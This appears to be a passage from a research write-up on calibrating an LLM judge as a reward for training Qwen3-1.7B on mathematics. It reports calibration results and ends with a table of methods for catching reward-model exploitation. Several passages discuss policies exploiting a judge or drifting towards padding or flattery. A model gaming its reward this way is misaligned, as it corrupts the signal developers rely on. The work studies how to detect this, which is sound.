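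The judge estimates the probability p that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. The researchers ask the question with the options in both orders, average the results and adjust them:

reward = σ(a · log[p/(1 − p)] + b)

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze them. The fitted values turn a raw probability of 0.80 into a reward of 0.71. The fit used no answers from the policy they were about to train, so this is a direct test of reuse.

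The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on this reward for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against the answer key. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten groups by predicted probability and averaged the difference between predicted and actual accuracy. The average difference was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same Qwen model without the special output layer. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge.

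The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards gave only 72.8%, so the judge's scores caused the improvement, though perhaps not because they were calibrated. The adjustment never changes the order of two answers, and the policy learns only from differences between answers to the same problem. The worse-calibrated judge reached 75.5%, and with only one run per reward, the 1.3-point difference could be due to chance.

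Calibration got worse on harder problems. In a second experiment, the researchers trained only on problems that the starting policy usually got wrong. The average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key. When the researchers applied the values of a and b fitted on mathematics to Python exercises, the calibration error was 0.142. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced it to 0.090.

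These results probably don't extend far beyond tasks with checkable answers. Whether a final answer is correct doesn't depend on which policy wrote it or on anyone's taste, and a judge this much larger than the policy can often solve the problem itself. The right score for a piece of advice isn't fixed in this way. On RewardBench 2, which includes less checkable tasks, the judge chose correctly 85% of the time, compared with 89% for an ordinary Skywork reward model. Measuring calibration during training also relied on an answer key. For open-ended tasks, people would have to label the policy's outputs as it changed, so the developer would be paying for new feedback anyway.

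### What each method needs

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance forecast | The current policy and both reward models | Scoring a few thousand answers | Behaviour absent from the samples |
| PoEM | Several policies trained from one starting model | Scoring a sample and running all the policies at once | Rewards unlike the earlier ones |
| Reweighting | The old comparisons and the probabilities of the policy that wrote them | 19% more training time in the summarisation test | Answers absent from the old data |
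| Fresh comparisons | Annotators or a trusted judge | New labels and another training run each round | Behaviour that appears after the last round |
| Ensemble | Several reward models, preferably with different pretraining | Every reward model scores every answer | Errors that all members share |
| Recalibration | About 100 labelled answers to similar tasks | Fitting two numbers | Wrong rankings, which it leaves unchanged |

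Reweighting is impossible and PoEM is usually impractical for a developer who has downloaded a reward model and has no access to its training data. The covariance forecast is the natural first check because it needs only scores and takes a small fraction of the time of a training run. If the forecast shows the policy moving towards padding or flattery, an ensemble helps only if its members score those answers differently, which the developer can check by scoring the same samples with each member. If they all score the padded answers highly, the remaining option is to collect new comparisons.
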